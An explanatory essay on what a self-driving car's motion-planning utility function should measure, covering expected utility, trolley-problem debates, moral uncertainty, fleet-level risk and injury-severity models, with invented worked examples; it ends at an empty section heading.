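# What a self-driving car's utility function should measure: harm, responsibility, duty and fairness

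## The choice the car makes and the function that scores it

A self-driving car's software does the steering, braking and accelerating. One part of that software, the motion planner, plans the car's path over the next few seconds. It scores many possible paths and passes the best one to the controls. The scores come from a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Engineers mostly reverse the sign and call it a cost function, so the car takes the path with the lowest cost.

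On an empty road, such a function mainly balances travel time against a smooth ride. When other people are near, it also determines who faces more risk if the car cannot protect everyone equally. Someone has to decide beforehand what the function measures and how much each thing counts, a task called value specification. On almost any view, the function should count deaths and injuries. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether it should also consider who caused the danger, whether the car may steer a danger towards someone who was not already in danger, and whether an even spread of risk is valuable for its own sake.

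### From candidate paths to a single manoeuvre

A trajectory is a planned path with speeds, so braking hard and coasting along the same line are two different trajectories. Planners generate candidate trajectories in different ways. *RACP* (2024), a paper on planning around unpredictable traffic, describes each trajectory by how far the car has travelled along a reference path at each moment and how far it is to the side of that path. Varying these distances produces the candidates. The planner in *SparseDriveV2* (2026) instead starts with a fixed set of predefined trajectories, each a series of positions at equal time intervals.

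Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the rest of the process as a loop of four steps, for a planner they built in Munich. First, the software samples trajectories from the car's current state and estimates the risk that each one brings to each road user. For this it needs a forecast of where everyone else will be. A neural network supplies one as a probability distribution: a most likely path for each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of less likely positions around it. Where the car's planned position overlaps with that spread, there is some probability of a collision. Second, the software sorts the trajectories by validity, so that one that exceeds a set limit on risk comes into play only if nothing better is available. Third, it computes a cost for every trajectory in the best class that still has members.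 Fourth, the car executes the cheapest, and after a single time step the whole procedure starts again. In symbols:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in T} J(\tau)$$

Here *T* is the set of candidates that survive the sorting, *J* is the cost function, and *τ\** is the trajectory the car drives.

Designers can express their values in a filter that runs before scoring, as well as in the cost function itself. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes how FrenetiX, an open-source planner that researchers run in simulation, first discards trajectories that are unsafe or physically impossible, then ranks the rest with a cost function the user writes. A limit in the filter acts as a constraint, so a trajectory that breaks it is rejected however low its cost would have been.

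The car drives only the first part of most plans because the loop soon restarts and produces a new one. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that FrenetiX computes a new trajectory at every control cycle, even when the old one would do. The paper's testing tool counts a change of plan only when two successive trajectories differ by more than a threshold. In *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026) timed a range of research planners on one data-centre graphics processor and measured 105 to 783 milliseconds per plan, or about 1.3 to 9.5 plans a second. Production cars use different hardware, so these figures give only an order of magnitude.

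Many recent planners don't use a cost function written entirely by hand. Xu and colleagues describe the common approach: a neural network proposes trajectories, a learned scorer rates them, and the planner returns the highest-rated one, even if all of them are poor. Engineers train the scorer to imitate a reference measure of good driving that covers safety, progress and comfort, so whoever writes that measure is specifying the values. Xu and colleagues test their method on NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving logs. One component of the NAVSIM score is the absence of *at-fault* collisions, so this routine engineering measure already includes a judgement about responsibility.

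Learned scores are also estimates, and they can be badly wrong on unfamiliar trajectories. When Xu and colleagues let one planner search for new trajectories using a scorer trained on a fixed set, the planner's benchmark result fell from 34.7 to 23.9 points.

### Utility, probability and risk

No planner knows what will happen if the car takes a given trajectory. The pedestrian may stop or run, and the tyres may slip. Each trajectory therefore leads to several possible outcomes, each with a probability, a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The standard way to score the trajectory is by its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

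$$EU(\tau) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \tau)\, U(o)$$

Suppose overtaking a parked van has a 0.9 chance of going smoothly, worth 10, and a 0.1 chance of ending in a scrape, worth −100. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. Waiting behind the van scores higher because it is worth 0 for certain. The probabilities come from sensors and forecasts, but whoever wrote the function chose the values 10 and −100.

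When people's safety is at stake, planners often use risk. Geisslinger and colleagues define a person's risk on a given trajectory as the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm it would do to that person, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (worst). A 0.02 chance of an injury with severity 0.5 is a risk of 0.01, the same as a 0.01 chance of the worst harm. Treating the two as equal is convenient, but it is also a value judgement.

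Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, define risk in nearly the same way, as expected collision severity, but argue that it can differ between the parties. A cyclist and a driver who hit each other face very different injuries. One party may also see more than the other. A car passing through another driver's blind spot may see that driver clearly, while the driver has no idea what the car is about to do.

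### The crossing case

The crossing case is a worked example that uses these terms. A self-driving car with one passenger approaches a pedestrian crossing. Two pedestrians are crossing against a red light, and the car is too close to be sure of stopping. Another person stands on the pavement. The car can brake in its lane, swerve onto the pavement, or swerve into a roadside barrier. The table gives each person's chance of death.

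| Option | Each of the two crossers | Person on the pavement | Passenger | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Swerve to the pavement | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Swerve into the barrier | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The numbers are invented, and they are round so that the sums are easy to check. The case leaves out nonfatal injuries and gives death a severity of 1, so each person's risk is their chance of dying.

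Expected deaths are an average, not the chance that somebody dies. If cars braked in lane in a thousand such situations, about 400 pedestrians would die. About 360 of the situations would involve at least one death if the two pedestrians' deaths were independent, and about 200 would if the two always lived or died together.

If the utility function counts only deaths, as a negative number, the three expected utilities are −0.40, −0.30 and −0.35, and the car swerves towards the person on the pavement. Many people will object because of facts that the last column leaves out: the crossers stepped out against a red light, the person on the pavement had no part in any of it, and the passenger is the only one the car is there to carry. The best and worst options differ by only a tenth of an expected death, so a function that includes some of these facts can change the ranking without giving them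 enormous weight. For each of the three options, a reasonable person could defend some utility function that ranks it first.

### The quarrel over trolley problems

This case resembles the trolley problem. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Many people accept the first killing and reject the second, although each would kill one person to save five. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) takes the trolley problem to be the question of why some people, using some methods, may kill a smaller number to save a greater one, while others, using other methods, may not. Around 2015 the press began to present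 similar cases with self-driving cars instead of trolleys, and a research team later collected judgements on such cases from millions of people.

Critics think the comparison is misleading. Their simplest complaint is that most drivers will never have to choose whom to hit, and some recorded deaths had a different cause. Nyholm describes a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. No change to the utility function would have helped the man in the Tesla, because a planner can only score dangers the car has detected.

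Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects on technical grounds. The bystander makes one decision and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a long sequence of decisions on incomplete information. Roff expects most self-driving cars to rely on something like a partially observed Markov decision process. This models an agent that cannot see all of its surroundings, so it keeps a running estimate of their state and picks actions by the reward it expects over time. In this model, the outcome at a crossing depends in large part on whether the car slowed down on the approach, several decisions earlier.

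The timing of the moral choice also differs, because a bystander reacts on the spot, while engineers decide the car's response long before the event, for every vehicle that will run the software. Some critics infer that the choice is a matter for public rules and not for one person's conscience. But advance programming does not by itself make thought experiments irrelevant. Nyholm points out that in 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance that somebody had to program either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if that meant hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes and disagrees with, thinks that designers who have the time to get it right bear more responsibility for a bad result.

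The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues against focusing on trolley cases. He writes that mundane situations raise the hard questions and that "extreme situations are a distraction." Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments against the relevance of trolley cases, including one he names the "Not Going to Happen Argument". Nyholm defends them more modestly. He thinks comparing them with the choices self-driving cars face is useful even where the two differ, because working out the differences is a good way to find what matters.

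A worked example can answer much of the criticism. The crossing case uses probabilities instead of the trolley problem's certain deaths, and it tests a function that engineers write in advance. It leaves out the earlier decisions that brought the car to the crossing at that speed, as well as travel time and comfort, which a real cost function has to weigh every day. It is also a rare event, which would be a strong objection if planners used separate moral rules for emergencies. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues describe drops the terms for mobility and comfort when no valid trajectory is left, but it weighs people's risks against each other with the same term it uses on an ordinary trip.

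That term matters on ordinary trips because speed, passing distance and lane position all distribute risk. Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist on a two-lane road. If it passes close, most of the risk falls on the cyclist. If it crosses the centre line, it shifts some of that risk to its own passenger and to oncoming drivers. If it stays behind, it lowers the risk of a collision with the cyclist or an oncoming vehicle but delays its passenger. Almost every such trip ends without harm whichever the car does. But a company that sets the passing distance for a whole fleet makes the same choice millions of times, so a difference of one death per million passes changes how many people die.

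Tolksdorf and colleagues measured this kind of shift in simulation. They ran a planner through 683 scenarios of turning, merging and motorway driving, and had it minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. In one routine left turn at a T-junction, the car went first when it minimised only its own risk, but stopped to let another vehicle pass when it minimised the average. Across all scenarios, minimising the average raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with minimising only that risk, and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the other vehicles did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how well those vehicles could predict it.

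## What expected utility leaves undecided

Calculating expected utility requires a utility for every outcome. A car's sensors can help estimate the chance that it will hit the person on the pavement, but they can't measure how bad that person's death would be compared with the death of the passenger or of someone crossing the road. Somebody has to make that comparison first.

Decision theory, which studies formulas such as expected utility, offers little help in choosing what a car's utility function should measure. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, describes the field as a source of tools for moral theories, not a moral theory itself. Decision theorists mostly study how to represent preferences mathematically and which risks it is rational to take, and they rarely discuss fairness, justice or individual rights.

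### Why a ranking is not enough

Almost everyone agrees that no harm is better than a serious injury, and that a serious injury is better than death. But a designer has to give the car more than this ranking, because expected utility also depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

Suppose a car must choose between two manoeuvres that endanger the same person. One carries a 10% chance of death and the other a 40% chance of serious injury; otherwise the person is unhurt. Being unhurt has a utility of 0 and death has a utility of −1. The table gives each manoeuvre's expected utility for two possible values of a serious injury.

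| Utility of a serious injury | 10% chance of death | 40% chance of serious injury | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.04 | Risks the injury |
| −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.20 | Risks the death |

The three outcomes rank in the same order in both rows, but the car chooses opposite manoeuvres. Its choice changes when an injury has a utility of −0.25, which makes it a quarter as bad as death. The road and the probabilities are also the same, so only a judgement about how bad injuries are can settle which manoeuvre is right.

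The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a more everyday example, in which a walker expects rain with probability 0.6. If staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10, carrying one is worth 5 and getting wet is worth 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

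Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. A designer could set death at −100 and injury at −10, or add 7 to every number, and the car would choose as before. Economists call a scale with meaningful gaps cardinal, and Quiggin (2002) notes in *Expected utility* that utilities can be averaged only on such a scale.

### What the representation theorem proves

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one of the main arguments for the expected-utility rule. They set four conditions for a person's preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, to be coherent. The person can compare any two lotteries. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse her preference between them. And if she ranks B between A and C, some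 gamble between A and C is as good to her as B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

We can measure a person's utility for a serious injury by asking what chance of death she would accept to avoid it. If she is indifferent between the injury and a 10% chance of death, the injury has a utility of −0.1. If the figure is 50%, the utility is −0.5. She can then replace each injury in a gamble with the matching chance of death and compare gambles by their total chance of death.

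The proof derives utilities from preferences. It gives her no reason to be indifferent at 10% instead of 50%, because both answers are coherent. The same is true of the crossing case. A designer who weights every death equally sends the car to the pavement. Another counts the bystander's death as one and a half deaths, gets 0.45 for the pavement, and picks the barrier at 0.35. A third counts each crosser's death as half a death, gets 0.20 for braking, and keeps the car in its lane. All three meet every condition of the theorem, and so would a designer who wanted as many deaths as possible. According to Quiggin, von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal form of their utilities had any normative significance, meaning any bearing on what people ought to value.

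The economist John Harsanyi came closer to deriving ethics from decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that he added two premises to expected utility theory, which were impartiality between people and the principle that an option should be preferred if it is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account. He used these premises to derive a form of utilitarianism for a fixed group of people. A designer who accepted the whole argument would have much of a utility function. But the added premises are moral ones, and somebody would still have to judge how bad an injury is for the person who suffers it.

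### Whose preferences would a car have?

Many decision theorists would object that nobody has to supply utilities. On their view, a utility measures what an agent prefers, so an observer can work out the numbers from the agent's preferences without anyone settling values beforehand.

This account makes sense for people, who have preferences before anyone models them. A car has none until someone writes its cost function or trains its scorer. If the car then behaved consistently enough, an observer could derive utilities from its behaviour, but they would only describe what the engineers had already built. The inference is disputed even for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rational choice cites several philosophers who point out that a person's choices can fit a utility function without the person having one. The same choices also fit a model on which the person does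 not maximise expected utility at all.

A designer could use somebody else's preferences instead. But the owner, the pedestrians, the manufacturer and the government may want different things from a car at a crossing, so choosing whose preferences to use is already a large part of specifying the car's values. Combining their preferences requires interpersonal comparison of utilities. If Alice's and Bob's utilities each measure only their own preferences, there is no basis for treating her 10 as equal to his 10. Any method of learning utilities from the public therefore has to set how much a unit of one person's utility counts relative to a unit of another's.

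### Averaging over moral theories

A designer who is unsure which values are right might treat that doubt like any other uncertainty. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, two business ethicists, proposed this for self-driving cars in 2017. The designer gives each moral theory a probability, scores every option on each theory, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option.

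One advantage of the rule is that it takes the stakes into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral uncertainty describes someone who is 49% confident that the animals of some species have moral standing, and who could slightly benefit a human by massively harming those animals. Following only the most probable theory would permit the harm, which looks reckless.

Suppose we are equally confident in two theories about the crossing case. The first counts only expected deaths, and the second adds a penalty of 0.20 to that count for driving at a bystander.

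| Option | First theory | Second theory | Average | Average, with the second theory's numbers divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.22 |
| Swerve to the pavement | −0.30 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.175 |
| Swerve into the barrier | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.1925 |

The barrier comes out best in the fourth column, and the pavement in the last. Yet dividing all of the second theory's numbers by ten doesn't change how that theory ranks any option or gamble. The average depends on how many units of one theory equal a unit of the other, which neither theory specifies. This exchange rate looks obvious here because both theories count deaths. Philosophers have suggested using such points of agreement to set the rate, but this works only for theories that are already closely related.

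Ted Lockhart, who revived interest in moral uncertainty with a book in 2000, proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. In the crossing case, his rule selects the barrier. But the rule makes the exchange rate between theories depend on which options are available, so the rate would change several times a second in a planner that generates new trajectories every cycle. A later proposal equalises the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options. This avoids the shifting rate but requires weighting infinitely many possible options, and it is hard to see a principled way to do that.

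Some moral theories don't assign numbers to acts. Kant's ethics sorts acts by whether they violate a moral law, but it has no scale for weighing some number of lies against a murder. Voting rules can combine theories that only rank acts, but a ranking omits how much better one act is than another, which averaging was meant to take into account.

Researchers have tried to account for moral uncertainty despite these problems. VentureBeat's *Uber researchers investigate whether AI can behave ethically* describes a team that considered agents acting under uncertainty about which ethical theory to follow. At TU Delft, Andreia Martinho, Maarten Kroesen and Caspar Chorus built a working model of moral uncertainty using a latent class choice model, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their patterns of choice, and illustrated it with transport policy. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation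 Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish work on machine ethics, which typically combines moral values, from work on value alignment, which tends to combine the views of different people. The distinction matters for such models because the probability that a theory is correct is different from the share of the public that holds it, and a designer who averages has to decide which of the two the weights represent.

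Averaging across ethical theories can help a designer who has already written a utility function for each theory and set a rate of exchange between them. This requires the designer to specify more values than using a single theory does.

### Counting only deaths

Telling cars to minimise expected deaths gives them a utility function with moral assumptions, even if a company does it to avoid taking sides on these questions. The function gives nonfatal injuries no weight, so a car would choose an action certain to seriously injure ten people if it lowered one person's chance of death by one in a million. It also gives every death the same weight, whoever created the danger. Counting all lives equally is a serious moral position that may be right, but it needs a moral defence.

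The instruction also leaves open whether to count deaths or fatal crashes. If the two crossers always live or die together, then in a thousand such situations braking causes 400 deaths in 200 fatal crashes, while swerving to the pavement causes 300 deaths in 300 fatal crashes. A company that judges its cars by fatal crashes will have them brake, and one that judges them by deaths will have them swerve. Counting crashes gives no weight to the second death in a crash, but braking comes out ahead whenever that death gets less than half the weight of the first.

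Few people would defend discounting a second life in this way. But the example shows that a utility function determines how a small chance of a large loss compares with a larger chance of a small one. People disagree about that comparison even when they agree that every life counts the same.

### One driver or a whole fleet

Many people would take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory can explain this if the second and third hundred pounds matter less to them than the first. But that explanation fails if every life is equally valuable and someone prefers saving one life for certain to a gamble that would save more on average. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this "pure" risk aversion, a reluctance to gamble that goes beyond the value of the outcomes.

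Whether expected utility theory allows this depends on what utility means. If utility is just whatever number represents a person's preferences, the theorist can choose a utility function that reflects that person's caution. If utility measures how good an outcome is, the person has to be neutral about risk. Thoma argues that engineers mostly follow the second approach. They specify the car's goals and the trade-offs between them, then build it to maximise the expected value of the resulting utility function. This makes the car risk neutral, usually without anyone having argued that it should be.

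Thoma's first example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. It will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral centre chooses the second because it saves 1.5 lives on average, and would still do so if the chance of saving three fell to 34%. Thoma finds nothing irrational or immoral in choosing the certain rescue.

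In Thoma's second example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane, even after reflection, to avoid any chance of killing two people.

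What the car should do then depends on whom it acts for, and she calls this question the moral proxy problem. The car might stand in for the individual user, who would otherwise have been driving, and should then follow that person's considered judgement, including any caution about risk. Designers might offer adjustable risk settings or, where the user's attitude to risk is unknown, adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Or the car might stand in for the designers and regulators, who answer for every car running the software and face the same choice many thousands of times.

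The gamble looks better when many such choices are considered together. If a hundred rescue centres all take it, and the results are independent, they save 150 people on average and have less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the hundred they could have saved for certain. In 100,000 independent lane-change situations, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. On these figures, the chance that changing lanes turns out worse overall is roughly one in ten thousand. Thoma argues that insisting on the cautious option looks unreasonable when the cases are viewed together in this way.

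People often refuse a single gamble but accept a long series of the same gamble. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even bet to win $200 or lose $100 but offered to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson thought this inconsistent, assuming the colleague would refuse a single bet however much he had already won or lost. He would then refuse the hundredth bet. Knowing that, he would treat the 99th as the last and refuse it too, and so on back to the first. A person who holds both attitudes has to reconcile them. With self-driving cars, though, a user who faces the choice perhaps once can be cautious, while a company that faces it constantly can be neutral about risk. They can want different software without either being inconsistent.

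Agreeing on a common rule will not always resolve the conflict. If every car is safer when all cars drive considerately, each user has a reason to accept a shared standard. But in the lane-change case, one car's choice does not improve the odds for any other, so a cautious user gains nothing by giving way.

Thoma does not choose between the two. In favour of the individual user, she cites the idea that companies and governments should let people decide matters on which reasonable people differ, and the burden on owners who feel responsible for choices they would not have made. But siding with the user almost certainly makes the total outcome worse. She also criticises the habit of considering one car at a time. Her example is the Moral Machine, an MIT website that collected judgements on crash dilemmas from January 2016 to July 2020 and framed each dilemma as a single car's choice. A reader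 of her article added that if a person may reasonably choose either rescue, the designer cannot settle the choice by copying human judgement.

For self-driving cars the fleet view seems stronger, because the company does make the choice repeatedly. The appeal to personal freedom is also weak when other people bear the risk. In the lane-change case, the passenger is safe, while a pedestrian and two strangers in another car are at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Lara Buchak's proposal that a decision-maker should weigh the effects on a person by that person's own attitude to risk, where it is known. At a crossing, that would mean using the attitudes of pedestrians the car has never encountered. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a similar choice for AI agents in general, between having an agent copy its user's risk attitude and having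 developers set or tightly constrain the agent's attitude.

The fleet view depends on the gambles being independent, but cars with the same software can fail together. If an update makes every car misjudge the speed of traffic behind it in heavy rain, the lane changes go wrong in the same storm. In the extreme case, where a single coin toss decided all hundred rescues, the gamble would save either 300 people or nobody. Repetition would then be no reason to take it, and a regulator could reasonably prefer to save 100 people for certain. So a company can more easily defend risk neutrality for dangers that vary from car to car than for faults the whole fleet shares.

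### Deciding before anyone is in danger

Programming a car differs from driving one in timing as well as scale. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) rejects, on two grounds, the natural idea that a machine may do exactly what an impartial human may do in the same situation.

First, people can learn how a machine will behave and adjust. Francis and Karhu imagine a police force whose robots respond to every kidnapping by killing hostages and kidnappers alike. A human who ordered this during a real kidnapping would act wrongly. But if the policy were public and no one took a hostage again, adopting it might be permissible. Cars raise a milder form of the same issue. If pedestrians learned that cars always swerve away from people who cross on red, more of them might do so, and a company that compared only the three manoeuvres would miss that risk. The size of this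 effect is an empirical question.

Their second reason is that a programmer does not know who the victims will be. Philosophers distinguish identified lives, such as a particular miner trapped underground, from statistical lives, the unknown people who will die if a safety standard is lower. In Francis and Karhu's example, three unconscious patients with blood types A, B and AB have a disease that will enter one of three equally likely stages. Each stage spares a different blood type and kills the other two patients. A drug cures the two who would have died but kills the one who would have lived. Once the stage is known, giving the drug means killing a particular patient who would have lived in order to save two others, which most people are reluctant to do. Before the stage is known, the drug cuts every patient's chance of death from two thirds to one third. At that point it seems permissible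 to program a robot to give the drug later, even though the robot will have identified the victim by the time it acts.

One reply is that ignorance should make no difference. Giving the drug will turn out to be wrong whichever stage arrives, so it must be wrong now. Francis and Karhu answer that few people accept this reasoning elsewhere. Most would save one person's life rather than cure any number of headaches, yet they do not want to stop aspirin deliveries, even though the extra traffic is bound to kill someone. Francis and Karhu add that it would plainly be acceptable to give a drug that affected only one patient and halved that patient's risk. Giving each of the three patients such a drug amounts to treating them all at once.

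The philosopher Johann Frick takes the stricter view that every stage of a procedure, including stages that a machine carries out, must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens. Francis and Karhu reply that a machine is not a moral agent, so only the human decisions to program and deploy it need justification. That reply is most convincing when nobody can intervene later. If an engineer could override the robot once the victim was known, she would seem obliged to do it, and the original program would have been pointless. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that no one can override, or treating the program like a fair lottery whose result people should respect. The limited claim is harder to apply to a car if its maker can update the software or a passenger can take the wheel, though hardly anyone could intervene in the second before a crash.

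The rarity of a collision gives a programmer less freedom than ignorance does. Some philosophers have suggested that a car may disregard certain moral limits in a collision that it will almost never face. Francis and Karhu calculate that if each car has a 0.01% chance of such a collision and the company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them ever faces one is about 0.0045%.

The argument from unknown victims also applies to the crossing case. If everyone were equally likely to be either crosser, the person on the pavement or the passenger, each person's chance of death would be 0.10 if the car braked, 0.0875 if it hit the barrier and 0.075 if it swerved to the pavement. Swerving would therefore be best for everyone, but that might not be enough to justify it. In a variation on Kamm's ambulance case, the philosophers Mogensen and MacAskill imagine a community that gives its ambulances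 an AI-controlled braking system. The system will not stop for a pedestrian when more people on board would die if it did, and nobody can override it. Installing the system could be in everyone's interest beforehand, yet doing so seems wrong. Francis and Karhu claim only that a policy has some justification if it is in everyone's interest beforehand.

Real people's chances aren't equal, either. Someone who walks everywhere, always waits for the green light and never rides in a self-driving car can only be the person on the pavement. Her chance of death is 0.30 if the car swerves towards her and zero otherwise, so she can object to the policy before anyone knows who will be standing there.

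## How harm is defined and measured

In the crossing case, everyone either dies or is unhurt. Most real collisions injure people without killing them, so a planner must estimate how severe each possible impact would be as well as how likely it is. It has to calculate that severity for every candidate trajectory, several times a second, which leaves no time for a detailed simulation of a human body.

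### From an impact to a number

Geisslinger and colleagues use two short formulas. One gives the sudden change in each party's velocity, a rough guide to how violent the impact is. For road users A and B with masses *m* and speeds *v*, whose directions of travel differ by an angle *α*, A's change is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

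Here *v*<sub>rel</sub> is their speed relative to each other. Two cars that each travel at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) have a relative speed of 20 m/s if they meet head-on and zero if one follows the other. The fraction in front of *v*<sub>rel</sub> comes from the conservation of momentum, assuming the two move off together after the impact. The lighter party has the larger change in velocity.

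If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 1,500/1,575 × 10, or about 9.5 m/s, and the car's by 75/1,575 × 10, or about 0.5 m/s. Mass also matters on ordinary trips. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, and moving left increases the risk to the car's passengers. If a 15,000 kg truck hit the car at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the car's speed would change by about 9.1 m/s, nearly as much as the pedestrian's, although the bodywork would protect the people inside.

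The other formula turns the change in velocity into a severity *H* between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

This is a logistic curve, which starts near 0, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. The coefficients *c*₀ and *c*₁ set where it climbs and how steeply, and *c*<sub>area</sub> adjusts for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted them to the Crash Report Sampling System, a US government database of road crashes. They fitted one curve for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

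The curve estimates the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. Doctors and crash researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (practically unsurvivable), and a person's MAIS is the highest grade among their injuries. MAIS3+ means at least one injury of grade 3 ("serious") or above. A broken thigh bone is typically grade 3.

The table shows such a curve applied to the 75 kg pedestrian, with invented coefficients (*c*₀ = 5, *c*₁ = 0.5 and *c*<sub>area</sub> = 0).

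| Car's speed at impact | Change in pedestrian's speed | Chance of serious injury or worse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.8 m/s | 0.07 |
| 10 m/s | 9.5 m/s | 0.44 |
| 15 m/s | 14.3 m/s | 0.90 |
| 20 m/s | 19.0 m/s | 0.99 |
| 30 m/s | 28.6 m/s | 1.00 |

With a 0.02 chance of hitting the pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's risk is 0.02 × 0.44, or about 0.009.

A trajectory lasts several seconds, and the car might hit the same person at any point along it. Because these possible collisions are not independent, Geisslinger and colleagues take the highest product of probability and severity at any one moment as the person's risk for the whole trajectory, rather than adding up the risks. Driving close beside a cyclist for four seconds therefore scores no worse than doing so for one second, if the worst moment is the same.

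### What the severity model leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately exclude property damage and a person's age, sex and quality of life from their measure of severity. Leaving out these personal characteristics is in line with the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. They treat impacts on the left and right of a vehicle as having the same effect, because the crash data would otherwise have biased the model against front-seat passengers. They also decline to judge in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

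That last omission affects what the car does. Since *H* is the chance of a serious injury or worse, a person's risk is in effect their chance of being seriously injured or killed, and the model counts a broken thigh bone the same as a death. In the table, braking from 30 to 20 m/s before hitting the pedestrian lowers the severity by only about 0.01, because serious injury is almost certain at both speeds, but it could well save the pedestrian's life. The real coefficients will differ from these invented ones, but every logistic curve levels off somewhere, and the chance of death can keep rising after the chance of serious injury has levelled off.

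A severity model that used age only to predict injuries would give older people more protection, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 25-year-old to be seriously injured by the same impact. Using age to value the years a person has left would give older people less protection. Leaving age out of the model avoids valuing people by their remaining years, but it underestimates the danger to frail people.

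### Injury classes, money and life-years

The simplest alternative to a severity between 0 and 1 is a set of ranked classes, such as slight, serious and fatal. But calculating expected utility requires knowing how much worse one class is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Averaging grades on the Abbreviated Injury Scale doesn't solve this, because the scale doesn't imply that a grade 6 injury is twice as bad as a grade 3 injury. The Munich model avoids this problem by using the probability of an injury at or above a chosen grade.

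Economists use money to measure how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, a sum called the value of a statistical life. Governments use such values to decide which road improvements are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation also values injuries as fractions of a death, and puts a serious (grade 3) injury at about a tenth. In the earlier choice between a 40% chance of serious injury and a 10% chance of death, a car using that fraction would risk the injury.

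Values of life based on what people pay to reduce their own risks depend on what they can afford, so a poor district's lives would count for less than a rich one's if each district had its own figure. Governments usually avoid this by using one figure for everyone, which is a moral decision rather than a finding from spending data. What people pay to reduce their own small risks also doesn't show what risks a stranger's car should be allowed to impose on them.

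Counting life-years weights each death by how long the person would otherwise have lived. Suppose both crossers are 80 and have ten years left, the person on the pavement is 20 and has sixty, and the passenger is 40 and has forty. Braking then loses 0.40 × 10 = 4 expected life-years, hitting the barrier loses 14, and swerving to the pavement loses 18, so the car brakes. If the crossers were 20 and the person on the pavement 80, braking would lose 24 life-years and swerving to the pavement only 3. Health economists often also weight each year by its quality, so a year with a disability counts for less than a year in full health. Many people object to this weighting when hospitals ration treatment, and the objection seems at least as strong when a car is choosing whom to endanger.

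### Limits on adding up harms

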